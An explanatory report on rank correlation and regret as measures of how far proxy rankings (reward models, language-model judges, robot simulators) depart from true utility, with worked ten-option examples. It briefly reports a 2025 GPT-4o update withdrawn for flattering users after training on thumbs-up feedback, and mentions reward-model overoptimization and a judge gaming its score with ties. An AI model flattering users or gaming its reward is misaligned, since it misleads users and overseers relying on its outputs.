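# Rank correlation and regret as measures of how far a proxy ranking departs from true utility

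## Proxy scores, true utility and the choices they drive

Rank correlation and regret measure how well a proxy score ranks a set of options. A proxy stands in for a value that people care about but cannot measure for every option. Rank correlation compares the proxy's full ranking with the ranking the real value would produce. Regret is the real value lost by choosing the proxy's top option instead of the best one. Machine-learning researchers use both measures because they rely on easily computed scores to make important choices, such as which of several drafted answers a chatbot sends or which trained controller goes onto a robot.

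In this report, an option is anything that someone can rank and choose, such as an answer, a design or a trained model. Its true utility is the value that the choice ought to serve, whether or not anybody can observe that value. A proxy is the score or learned ranking that people use in place of true utility. A policy is a rule or model that acts or answers, such as a chatbot or the program that moves a robot arm. The options are often policies, as when a team that has trained forty of them has to decide which one to run.

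People usually use a proxy because measuring true utility takes too much time, labor or equipment. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post, gives two examples of what the company would like to improve, the helpfulness of a response and the accuracy of a claim. A person has to check each of these carefully, and a training run produces far more answers than people can check. In robotics, every trial ties up a physical robot and a human operator. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy that can do more things also needs testing on more things. Sometimes measuring true utility is dangerous, as when trying forty treatment rules on patients to find the worst one could harm them.

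### Three proxies in use

A reward model is trained on people's preferences about a sample of answers. It learns to score answers that nobody has judged by predicting what those people would think of them.

The simplest way to use one is best-of-n: draw n candidate answers to the same prompt, score them all, and keep the highest scorer. The model that writes the answers stays as it was. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models for users whose tastes differ, draws 16 candidates per prompt. OpenAI tried the method on WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions. Four candidates were enough for a significant gain in human preference. With 64, the method beat a version of WebGPT that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. (The 64 attempts also got to browse many more websites,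 which may account for part of the win.)

The other standard use of a reward model is reinforcement learning, which uses the score to train the policy to write higher-scoring answers. *Personalized RewardBench* covers both uses. It ranks reward models by how good the resulting policies are and compares that ranking with the one from its own test questions. In that comparison, the reward models are the options and the benchmark is the proxy.

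A language-model judge does a similar job, usually without special training. Someone gives a general-purpose language model a set of criteria and another model's output, and asks it for a grade. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier finding that strong ones reach over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat. It also reports that swapping the order of two answers can change the verdict, and that judges favour their own output, which later work traced to how familiar the text is to them. A judge can also be consistent but inaccurate. In one study, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

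*DSArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that analyse data, had three judges vote on 500 pairs of analyses in the same blind format its human users had. It counts how often each judge's vote matches the human one. It also builds a leaderboard from each judge's votes and checks whether the models rank in the same order as on the human leaderboard. A judge can get many single votes wrong and still rank the models correctly if its errors cancel out.

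The last of the three proxies is a simulator, which lets a robotics team score policies without running a real robot. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a video model. Each simulated trial starts from the opening camera images of a real trial. The policy chooses a movement, the video model generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy responds to those images. This repeats for thirty seconds. A language model that can read images then grades the video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. Scoring eight policies over 4,186 simulated trials took only about 100 hours of high-end graphics-processor time.

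Errors in either part affect the final score. If an object vanishes from the generated video halfway through, the policy cannot put it where it belongs, and a pass-or-fail grader would count this as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues therefore give partial marks for whatever the policy achieved before the video went wrong.

### What a proxy is checked against

Before trusting a proxy, people usually compare it on a limited set of options with a reference measure, a better measurement that stands in for true utility. The reference measure is human votes for *DSArena* and, for RoboWorld, the leaderboard of RoboArena, a large benchmark run on real robots. RoboWorld's ranking nearly matches RoboArena's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.970. Spearman correlation compares two orders on a scale from -1 (fully reversed) to 1 (identical).

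Researchers can also check one proxy against another, which they then check against human ratings. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a reward model picks an answer, and a language-model judge grades the pick using criteria for the particular user. The judge's verdicts matched human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's 2,830 pairs.

Human ratings are also a proxy for true utility. OpenAI concedes that human preferences can fail to capture what people really care about, and sets the problem aside. Three years later, the company encountered this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, as Lambert describes in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and withdrew it three days later because it endorsed nearly anything users told it. Part of the training signal came from a reward model built on users' thumbs up and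 thumbs down. The update had done well on offline benchmarks. In A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others the old one, people preferred the new one. Expert testers said something felt off, but no test tracked flattery.

In that episode the reward signal and the main reference measures agreed, and both were wrong. Any rank correlation or regret computed from real data has the same weakness, because the calculation uses a reference measure in place of true utility. If the reference misses what the proxy misses, both statistics will look excellent.

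A proxy's agreement with true utility can also fade once people optimise for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The wording is later than the British economist Charles Goodhart's original observation, which he made about monetary policy in 1975. In best-of-n, the highest scorer among many candidates may be a very good answer or a mediocre one that the reward model overrates, and a wider search turns up more of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such a search can go before it does harm, which a check made beforehand on ordinary answers does not establish.

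### Order and cost

Given a reference measure, we can ask whether a proxy ranks the options in the same order as true utility, and how much true utility we lose by following the proxy.

The absolute level of the proxy scores affects neither rank correlation nor regret. Li and colleagues grant that a simulator "will always be an imperfect proxy for the real world", and they do not try to reproduce each robot's real success rate. They want the simulator to rank policies in the same order as real-world tests would. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found that policies scored slightly higher in its simulator than on real robots. It argues that this does no harm because a policy with a large lead in the simulator will probably lead in reality too, so a team can select candidates without real-world experiments. That is reasonable as long as the simulator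 inflates all the policies' scores about equally, but the order can change if it inflates some much more than others.

A proxy can overestimate some candidates more than others, and offline reinforcement learning provides a well-documented case. There, a policy learns only from logged data, such as records of what earlier robots or doctors did, because running an untested policy would be risky or expensive. Each choice of training settings yields a different policy, so someone has to choose among many candidates before any of them has run. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies per task with three algorithms and estimated the value of each from the logs. Because the tasks were simulated, they could then run every policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value. The estimates produced by training were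 too high on every task, and they overestimated policies from one algorithm, D4PG, the most. In the worst cases, which were tasks with a simulated humanoid body, D4PG appeared to produce the best policy when it had produced the worst.

Paine and colleagues judged their selection methods by Spearman's rank correlation and regret@k. Regret@k assumes that a team can run only the k policies with the highest estimates, and measures how far the best of those falls short of the best policy overall. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also scored rankings by both a correlation and a regret, so the pairing was already in use in offline reinforcement learning by 2020. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) then made it part of a shared benchmark, with between 10 and 96 policies per task and each policy's reference value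 based on at least 1,000 episodes.

Rank correlation suits a research group that tests every small change in a simulator and wants the whole ranking to be right, because a mistake between two mediocre versions can send the next month's work in the wrong direction. Regret is more useful to a hospital that will adopt a single treatment policy and doesn't need to know the order of the bad ones. Many teams fall between the two, using the proxy to draw up a shortlist and then examining the shortlist properly. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare, considers this two-stage procedure. It treats regret as the final test of a selection method, and uses rank correlation and the regret of a shortlist to check whether the method can find the promising candidates. Rank correlation is a unitless number between -1 and 1, while regret is measured in the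 same units as the utility, such as percentage points of success.

Outside offline reinforcement learning, people often report only how well a proxy agrees with true utility, then rely on that agreement when they use the proxy to make choices. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, describes how developers validate a language-model judge with one overall figure, such as its correlation with reference labels, and then use it to pick the best of n answers. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, finds the same habit in robotics. The public code for Li and colleagues' simulator comes with a recommendation to use its scores to choose among saved versions of a policy, based on a correlation and a related ranking statistic. Viola notes that neither that source nor the later robotics papers that use the same reasoning state how much such a choice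 can lose.

### Ten options and two proxies

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, argue that any comparison of methods should account for how many policies a team can run for real. In an appendix, they compare two rankings of ten policies with the true one to show how a rank correlation can mislead a team that wants to find the best policy in as few real runs as possible. The two rankings below are theirs. Their table has only ranks, so the utilities are an addition. Option A is worth 100, B is worth 90, and so on in steps of ten down to 10 for J.

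| Place | True order (utility) | Proxy 1 (true utility) | Proxy 2 (true utility) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (100) | E (60) | A (100) |
| 2 | B (90) | D (70) | B (90) |
| 3 | C (80) | C (80) | J (10) |
| 4 | D (70) | B (90) | I (20) |
| 5 | E (60) | A (100) | H (30) |
| 6 | F (50) | F (50) | G (40) |
| 7 | G (40) | G (40) | F (50) |
| 8 | H (30) | H (30) | E (60) |
| 9 | I (20) | I (20) | D (70) |
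| 10 | J (10) | J (10) | C (80) |

Anyone who follows Proxy 1 takes option E. Anyone who follows Proxy 2 takes option A.

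## Kendall's tau and its relatives

Proxy 1 reverses the top five options and gets the bottom five right. Proxy 2 gets the top two right and reverses the other eight. To see which ranking is closer to the true one overall, we can count the pairs of options that each proxy puts in the right order.

Ten options make 45 pairs. A pair is concordant if the proxy and true utility put its two options in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. In 1938 the British statistician Maurice Kendall proposed taking the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant ones. The result, Kendall's tau, runs from -1 to 1 as Spearman's correlation does, and it averages 0 when the two rankings have nothing to do with each other. With n options there are n(n - 1)/2 pairs, so if D of them are discordant and none are tied,

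tau = 1 - 4D / (n(n - 1)).

Proxy 1 reverses the block from A to E and keeps every other pair in the true order. Five options make ten pairs, so D = 10 and tau = 1 - 40/90 = 0.56. Proxy 2 reverses the eight options from C to J, so D = 28 and tau = 1 - 112/90 = -0.24. (D is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to sort the proxy's list into the true order.) By this measure, Proxy 1 is a much better ranking than Proxy 2, which is worse than the average random shuffle, even though following Proxy 1 loses 40 points of utility and following Proxy 2 loses none.

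### Spearman's coefficient

Spearman's coefficient, which Jeon and colleagues used to check RoboWorld, is the other common way to compare two rankings. It starts from how far each option has moved. If d is the difference between an option's place in the proxy's list and its place in the true order, then without ties

rho = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² - 1)).

In Proxy 1, A and E are each four places off, B and D are each two places off, and the other options are in their correct places. The squared differences add up to 40, so rho = 1 - 240/990 = 0.76. In Proxy 2, the eight reversed options are off by 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 places. Their squared differences add up to 168, so rho = -0.02.

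We can also compute Spearman's coefficient by counting pairs, as tau does, if we weight each pair by how many places apart its two options are in the true order. A and B are neighbours, so their pair has a weight of 1, while the pair A and J has a weight of 9. The 45 pairs have a total weight of 165, of which Proxy 1 reverses 20 and Proxy 2 reverses 84. Proxy 2 does better on rho than on tau because it correctly places A and B above the options at the far end of the list, and those pairs have large weights.

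One large displacement lowers rho more than several small ones that reverse the same number of pairs. Suppose a simulator ranks ten policies perfectly except that it puts the best one last. That makes nine discordant pairs, with a tau of 0.60 and a rho of 0.45. Another simulator reverses the first three policies, the next three and the three after that. It has the same number of discordant pairs and the same tau, but its rho is 0.85. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, worked out exactly how far apart the two coefficients can be. In a long list, a tau of 0.60 is compatible with any rho from 0.40 to 0.92.

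Tau and rho are on different scales, so one paper's tau can't be compared directly with another paper's rho. Even for two unrelated rankings of many options, where both coefficients are close to zero, rho is about one and a half times tau. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß, 2025) traces this result back to 1944.

### Pairwise accuracy

Researchers who build reward models usually report neither coefficient. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), they mainly use accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order. Without ties this is tau on another scale. If the share of concordant pairs is a, the share of discordant pairs is 1 - a, and

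tau = a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1.

Proxy 1 orders 35 of its 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 78%. Its tau is twice that accuracy minus one, or 0.56. Proxy 2 orders 17 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 38%. An accuracy of 75% sounds respectable but corresponds to a tau of only 0.5.

Converting between accuracy and tau requires both to cover the same pairs. A benchmark with one good and one bad answer per prompt gives accuracy only on those pairs, which may be much easier to rank than two typical answers from the same model. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a reward model for robots on camera images, reports both accuracy and tau, but on different pairs, so neither can be calculated from the other. Its accuracy covers any two moments in the same task, including moments from separate attempts. Its tau covers only consecutive moments within one attempt, where the true rewards are closer together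 and the order is harder to get right.

Because tau and accuracy count whole pairs, they move in steps. With ten options, tau can take 46 values, 0.044 apart. This can matter when someone uses tau to choose among proxies, because several may tie. In machine translation, the proxies are automatic metrics, which score translations in place of human raters, and the WMT conference compares them every year to find which agree best with people. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, looked at 21 metrics that had ranked 14 English-to-German translation systems. Pairwise accuracy could have taken 92 values, but the metrics had only 11 distinct scores, all between 0.626 and 0.813, and five metrics shared the same score.

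Soft pairwise accuracy gives partial credit instead. For each pair of systems, it uses the human ratings to estimate the confidence that one system is better, on a scale from 0 to 1, and does the same with the metric's scores. The score for the pair is one minus the difference between the two values. If the metric's scores strongly favor one system but the human ratings show a near-tie, the metric loses about half a point, even if both favor the same system. All 21 metrics got distinct scores this way, and across six data sets the number of statistically significant differences between metrics rose by 31% on average.

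### Three ways to treat a tie

A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. A judge that grades ten answers from 1 to 5 must give some of them the same grade, so ties are unavoidable. The formula that uses only D is then wrong, because it counts every tied pair as concordant.

An even coarser judge only passes or fails each of the ten options. It passes A to H and fails I and J. Each of the eight passes forms a correctly ordered pair with each of the two fails, so there are 16 concordant pairs and no discordant ones. The judge ties the other 29 pairs. Three standard coefficients have the same numerator, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs (here 16), but different denominators.

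| Coefficient | Divisor | Value for the coarse judge |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | All pairs: 45 | 0.36 |
| tau-b | Geometric mean of the pairs that true utility separates (45) and the pairs that the judge separates (16): 26.8 | 0.60 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | Pairs that both separate: 16 | 1.00 |

Tau-a is Kendall's original coefficient. When there are ties, its maximum is one minus the share of tied pairs, as *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages* (2023) proves in an appendix. The coarse judge ties 29 of 45 pairs, so its maximum is 1 - 29/45 = 0.36, which it reaches.

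Kendall introduced tau-b in 1945 to correct for ties. It reaches 1 only when the two rankings tie exactly the same pairs and order all the others the same way. Statistical software commonly computes tau-b when a user asks for Kendall's tau. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) points out that tau-b is hard to put into words. Gamma is easier to describe. Among the pairs that neither ranking ties, it is the share in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

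Pohle and colleagues prefer gamma to tau-b because gamma can always reach 1 when two variables are as strongly related as their ties allow. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) objects that gamma is "forgetful" about tied pairs and can give unnatural results. The objection seems right when checking a proxy that someone will use to choose. The coarse judge has a perfect gamma but gives no help in choosing among eight options worth between 30 and 100. A judge could also improve its gamma by giving equal grades whenever a comparison looked difficult.

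In practical terms, tau-a is twice the expected accuracy minus one, if the user breaks each of the judge's ties by tossing a coin. Half of the 29 tied pairs will come out right on average, so the expected accuracy is (16 + 14.5)/45, or 68%, and tau-a is 0.36. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same convention to measure a reward model's error, counting a pair tied in only one of the two rankings as half a mistake and a reversed pair as a full mistake.

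True utility, or at least the reference measure, can also have ties. If human raters gave two answers the same grade, neither order is correct. Somers' D, another relative of tau, therefore divides by the number of pairs that the reference separates, so a proxy is penalized for tying two answers that the raters graded differently, but not for ranking one above the other when their grades were equal. *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (2021) uses Somers' D to compare citation measures with a ranking of scientists by awards.

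Spearman's coefficient handles ties by giving tied options the average of the places they occupy. Options A to H each get place 4.5, and I and J each get 9.5. The shortcut formula with d² no longer works, so we calculate a Pearson correlation, which measures how close points lie to a straight line, on the places. For the coarse judge, the result is 0.70.

The same perfect but coarse set of verdicts has thus scored 0.36, 0.60, 0.70 and 1.00. The name given to a statistic does not always identify its formula. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) reports a "Kendall's tau" that runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree, counting shared ties as agreement. Without ties, 0.6 on that scale corresponds to an ordinary tau of 0.2.

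### How tie handling picks the winner

Suppose human raters give six translations the scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. A second scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks six pairs that the raters tied. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) use this example in *Ties Matter* to show that the usual coefficients don't reliably score the first metric higher. Tau-b is slightly higher for the first metric (0.78 against 0.77), but tau-a is higher for the second (0.60 against 0.47), and the second has a perfect gamma of 1.

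The problem is common because professional raters score a translation by marking its errors, and two translations without errors get the same score. In the English-to-German data from WMT 2022, the raters tied 53% of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues ranked 18 metrics on these data using several coefficients, and the table shows four of the metrics. Metric-X is a trained model that outputs decimals and hardly ever produces a tie. GEMBA-GPT-4 uses a grade from the language model GPT-4, and MaTESe adds up the errors it detects; both tie most pairs. The fourth is a control that gives every translation the same score.

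| Metric | tau-b (rank) | WMT's 2010 version of tau (rank) | Accuracy with calibrated ties (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | -0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | -0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| Same score for everything | 0.000 (17) | -1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

GEMBA-GPT-4 ranks first or fifteenth depending on which version of Kendall's tau is used. The 2010 version ignores pairs that the raters tied and counts a metric's tie on any other pair as a reversal, which heavily penalizes a metric that gives few distinct scores. Breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its score from -0.459 to about 0.15 without making it any better at judging translations.

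Tau-b has the opposite problem. WMT calculated it for each source sentence, across the systems' translations, and then averaged the results. If a metric gives all the translations of a sentence the same score, tau-b requires dividing by zero, and the sentence drops out of the average. MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X had the higher tau-b, 0.296 to 0.281. Deutsch and colleagues also raised Metric-X's tau-b substantially just by rounding its scores into a few wide bands, which dropped difficult sentences from the average.

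They propose a version of pairwise accuracy that counts a pair as correct if the metric orders it correctly or if both the metric and the raters tie it. This would be unfair to metrics that output decimals, so they add tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold, chosen to give the metric its highest accuracy. WMT's organisers adopted the method. But the control that ties everything gets 0.534, not far below the winner's 0.605, because the raters tied about 53% of the pairs. The best threshold also depends on how many ties the data contain, and for Chinese-to-English it did not carry over from one year to the next. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) cites later work that found such calibration unreliable.

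When accuracy falls, it helps to check the tie rate too. *SVGFaith* (2026), which tests scores that measure how faithfully a generated drawing matches its description, gradually widened the band within which it treated two scores as equal. At a band of 0.1, the accuracy of its own score fell from 0.898 to 0.748. The score reversed no more pairs than before, but it tied 21.3% of pairs, up from none. A user could fix those ties by going back to the finer scores, whereas a proxy with that many extra reversals would need retraining or replacing.

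### What tau does not depend on

Tau stays the same under any increasing rescaling of the scores. Doubling them, adding ten or taking logarithms leaves every pair in the same order. This helps when the scores have no natural unit, as with many reward models. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* argues that if we can only observe comparisons between two answers, it isn't clear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the order. The same property is a drawback for a team that plans to deploy every policy with a predicted success rate above 80%. If the simulator overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 points, tau will be perfect, but the team will deploy policies whose true rate is between 60% and 80%.

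Tau also does not depend on the size of the gaps between options. Proxy 1's tau would be 0.56 whether A was worth 101 or a million, as long as A stayed the best. Because tau counts every pair equally, outliers have a limited effect on it. Deutsch and colleagues took a set of noisy scores and added one point that lay far from the rest on both scales. The Pearson correlation was 0.99, which would suggest a nearly perfect metric, while tau was 0.82.

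The drawback is that many trivial mistakes can outweigh a few serious ones. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) looked at a deliberately handicapped metric that scores a translation without access to the source text, so it can measure how well the translation reads but not whether the meaning is right. It ranked sixth of 26 metrics on accuracy with calibrated ties, but sixteenth on a statistic that accounts for the size of each difference. They then built artificial metrics that each detected one type of error perfectly. The accuracy scores of these metrics correlated more strongly with how often their type of error occurred (0.66) than with how heavily human raters penalised it (0.30).

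Tau does not depend on where in the list an error falls. If Proxy 1 had ranked A to E correctly and reversed F to J instead, it would still have ten discordant pairs and a tau of 0.56. Its rho would also still be 0.76, because Spearman's coefficient depends on how far apart two options are, not on how close they are to the top. Treating errors the same throughout the list suits a team that needs the whole order. It also suits a ranking whose users will have different options open to them, since the best one available may be halfway down the list. Errors at the bottom are harmless to someone who will take only the top option, but tau still counts them in full, so statisticians have also devised coefficients that give more weight to the top.

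### How much tau varies by chance

With few options, a worthless proxy can easily get a good tau. To see how easily, suppose the proxy's order is completely random, and build its list by inserting the options one at a time, starting with the truly best. The i-th option to go in forms a discordant pair with each earlier option that ends up below it. That number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i - 1, so its variance is (i² - 1)/12. The insertions are independent, and adding up their variances gives n(n - 1)(2n + 5)/72 for the number of discordant pairs D. Since tau is 1 - 4D/(n(n - 1)), its variance is

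2(2n + 5) / (9n(n - 1)).

When ten options are ranked at random, tau has a variance of 0.062 and a standard deviation of about 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.41 for five options, 0.16 for 20 and 0.07 for 100. The usual test treats tau as roughly normal and rejects chance at the 5% level if tau is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which is 0.49 for ten options. Proxy 1's tau of 0.56 exceeds this threshold. Proxy 2's tau of -0.24 is about one standard deviation below zero, and a random ranking would be at least that far from zero roughly a third of the time.

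Passing the test means only that the order is unlikely to be pure luck. To estimate how good the proxy is, we need a confidence interval. Pohle and colleagues give one that estimates the variance from the data instead of assuming there is no association. For Proxy 1, with the adjustment they recommend for values near 1 or -1, the interval runs from about -0.10 to 0.87. It includes zero even though the test rejected zero, because the two methods use different variances. Both are approximations that work better with more than ten options. The interval treats the ten options as a sample from a larger population, such as all the policies a team might train. If these ten are the only options anyone will ever consider, and their true utilities are known exactly, then tau is 0.56 and has no sampling error.

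The variance formula also assumes no ties. Ties make tau-a vary less, and for large samples Pohle and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the variance by one minus the probability that three randomly drawn options all have the same score, once for each ranking. For a judge that passes 80% of options, that probability is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52, so the judge's ties alone reduce the variance to about half of what the standard formula gives.

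A more serious problem arises when the options are not independent of one another, as with successive saved versions of a policy, each of which develops from the one before. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) analyses an extreme case, two unrelated series in which every value is the previous one plus a random step. As the series get longer, tau between them does not converge to zero but the test's threshold does, so with enough data the test will nearly always find an association that isn't there. A simulator's scores and a robot's real success rates could likewise produce a high tau just because both drift over a long training run.

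## Regret: the true value lost by following the proxy

The 40 points of utility that a team loses by following Proxy 1, which leads it to take E instead of A, are the proxy's regret. If u stands for true utility,

regret = u(best available option) - u(option the proxy ranks first).

Regret is never negative. It is zero when the proxy ranks the best option first, as Proxy 2 does, whatever the order of the other nine.

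A team that can test several options before choosing needs the version for shortlists:

regret@k = u(best available option) - u(best option among the proxy's top k).

Proxy 1's top two are E and D, so regret@2 is 100 - 70 = 30. It falls to 20 at k = 3, when C is added to the shortlist, then to 10 at k = 4 and to zero at k = 5. A longer shortlist can never increase regret@k, because it still contains everything on the shorter one. Paine and colleagues assume that the team's tests of the k policies are reliable. If the tests are noisy, the team may pick the wrong policy from a good shortlist.

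Testing a few of the top-ranked options can make up for a poor first choice. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* compared estimators that used logged data to rank 96 policies for treating simulated patients with sepsis, with survival counted as 1 and death as -1. One estimator sometimes ranked first a policy whose true value was more than 0.5 below the best. At k = 5 and k = 10, regret was close to zero for every estimator.

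Regret@k is also useful for choosing training data for language models. Developers often choose a large model's dataset by training small models on each candidate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this practice on 23 datasets. It measured regret in validation loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. With the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, the small models' ranking had a Spearman correlation below 0.75 with the large model's. Regret could then exceed 0.25 when few datasets were shortlisted. Much smaller learning rates raised the correlation above 0.92 and reduced the regret.

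Regret is hard to measure because it requires knowing the true value of the best option. Wang and colleagues had to train large models on all 23 datasets and tune the training settings separately for each. The project took more than 20,000 training runs, including those for the small models.

### Normalised regret, recovery and top-1 accuracy

Whether a loss of 40 is large depends on how much the options differ. Normalised regret divides the loss by the gap between the best and worst options:

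normalised regret = regret / (u(best option) - u(worst option)).

For Proxy 1, this is 40/90, or 0.44. The value ranges from 0 for the best possible choice to 1 for the worst. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) interprets it as the percentage of performance lost by choosing from logged data instead of running the policies.

Papers normalise regret differently. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov subtract the worst option's utility from the chosen option's and divide by the gap in utility between the best and worst options. They call the result Regret@K, although higher is better. Proxy 1 would score 0.56 at k = 1, which matches its tau only by coincidence. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) divides regret by the best policy's value alone, which would give Proxy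 1 a score of 0.40. That score depends on where the utility scale has its zero, so adding 100 to every option's utility would halve it to 0.20 without changing the choice.

Recovery compares the proxy with random choice. It is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the proxy obtains:

recovery = (average u of the proxy's picks - average u of random picks) / (average u of the best options - average u of random picks).

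A random pick from the ten options is worth 55 on average, so Proxy 1's recovery is (60 - 55)/(100 - 55), or 11%. Its normalised regret of 0.44 is only slightly better than the 0.50 a random pick would average. Recovery is negative for a proxy that does worse than chance, and a proxy that put J first would score -100%.

Landesberg uses recovery to assess language-model judges that choose among several answers to each prompt. The formula averages over all prompts before dividing, so prompts whose answers differ a lot in quality count for more, and a prompt whose answers are all equally good has no effect.

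Landesberg also reports top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best answer. It can be very low even when regret is tiny. Suppose every prompt has four answers, worth 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.40, and a judge always picks the second best. Its top-1 accuracy is zero, but its average regret is only 0.01 and its recovery is 92%. Another judge picks the best answer on 90% of prompts and the worst on the other 10%. Its top-1 accuracy is 90%, but its average regret is 0.05 and its recovery is 62%. If each prompt has one correct answer worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, average regret is one minus top-1 accuracy.

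### What the utility scale has to mean

Regret subtracts one utility from another, so it makes sense only if the size of the difference is meaningful. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* calls regret@k a cardinal score for this reason and contrasts it with ordinal scores such as top-k precision, the share of the k best options that also appear in the proxy's top k. Ordinal scores, including tau, depend only on the order of the options. If we square all the utilities in the example, Proxy 1's tau stays at 0.56, but its normalised regret rises from 0.44 to 0.65.

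For one set of options, such a rescaling can't change which of two proxies has the lower regret, because the proxy with the better first choice does better on any scale that keeps the order. The scale matters when we average regret over several prompts. Suppose people grade answers from 1 to 5. One judge picks a 4 instead of a 5 on each of two prompts. Another picks the best answer on one prompt and a 1 instead of a 3 on another. Each judge has lost two grades in total, but they have done equal damage only if the difference between a 1 and a 3 is worth twice the difference between a 4 and a 5.

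Success rates avoid this problem when every success is worth the same. A robotics team with a regret of 40 percentage points can expect 40 extra failures in every 100 attempts. A team that knows only which answers are better, not by how much, can calculate top-1 accuracy but not regret.

### How the pool changes the result

Regret depends on which options are on the list. If someone adds an eleventh option worth 150 and Proxy 1 still ranks E first, Proxy 1's regret rises from 40 to 90, even though the team still gets E.

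Adding a bad option leaves regret at 40 if the proxy ranks it low, but improves the scaled measures. An eleventh option worth -100 would cut Proxy 1's normalised regret from 0.44 to 0.20 and raise its recovery from 11% to 32%. The same happened to a real judge in Landesberg's study, whose recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2% when the pool also included deliberately unhelpful answers. A team that wants to know how well a judge tells good answers apart should leave such easy cases out of the test, unless the judge will face them in use.

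Low regret also doesn't mean the chosen option is good. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) studies systems that recommend activities. It requires the expected regret of a recommendation to stay below a set tolerance, and separately tests whether the activity would leave the person worse off. If every available activity would do harm, recommending the least harmful one has zero regret.

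### Ties for first place

The definition of regret assumes that the proxy ranks one option first. The coarse judge from the previous section passes options A to H and fails I and J, so eight options share the top score. If the team takes A, regret is zero. If it picks one of the eight at random, the expected regret is 35. Viola breaks ties against the proxy, which means taking H, for a regret of 70.

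Random tie-breaking gives the loss a team can expect if it chooses among tied options at random. Viola's rule is suited to guarantees, because the loss can't be larger however the team breaks the tie. Software often takes the first tied option in the file. If someone has sorted the file from highest to lowest true utility, a judge that gives every option the same score will show zero regret under that rule.

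In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. A random pick has an expected quality of about 0.74, so the expected regret is 0.16. The worst pick would lose 0.22. In that study, the main judge's highest-scoring answer was tied with at least one other on 99% of prompts.

### When the best option is not available

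Because regret depends only on the first choice, it can be zero by luck. A random ranking of ten options has a one in ten chance of putting the best option first.

Proxy 2 does get A and B right, but the rest of its list is upside down. Suppose the team finds that A and B need hardware it doesn't have. The proxy's first remaining choice is J, worth 10, when C would have been worth 80. Proxy 2's regret goes from zero to 70, the most that anyone could lose with those eight options. The regret of each proxy changes with what is available:

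| Available options | Regret of Proxy 1 | Regret of Proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 0 |
| All except A | 30 | 0 |
| All except A and B | 20 | 70 |
| Only A and E | 40 | 0 |
| Only C and J | 0 | 70 |

Someone who publishes a check of a proxy usually doesn't know which options its readers will have. Viola therefore considers the most a reader could lose with any subset of the options. This worst-case loss is the largest gap in true utility between any two options that the proxy ties or puts in the wrong order.

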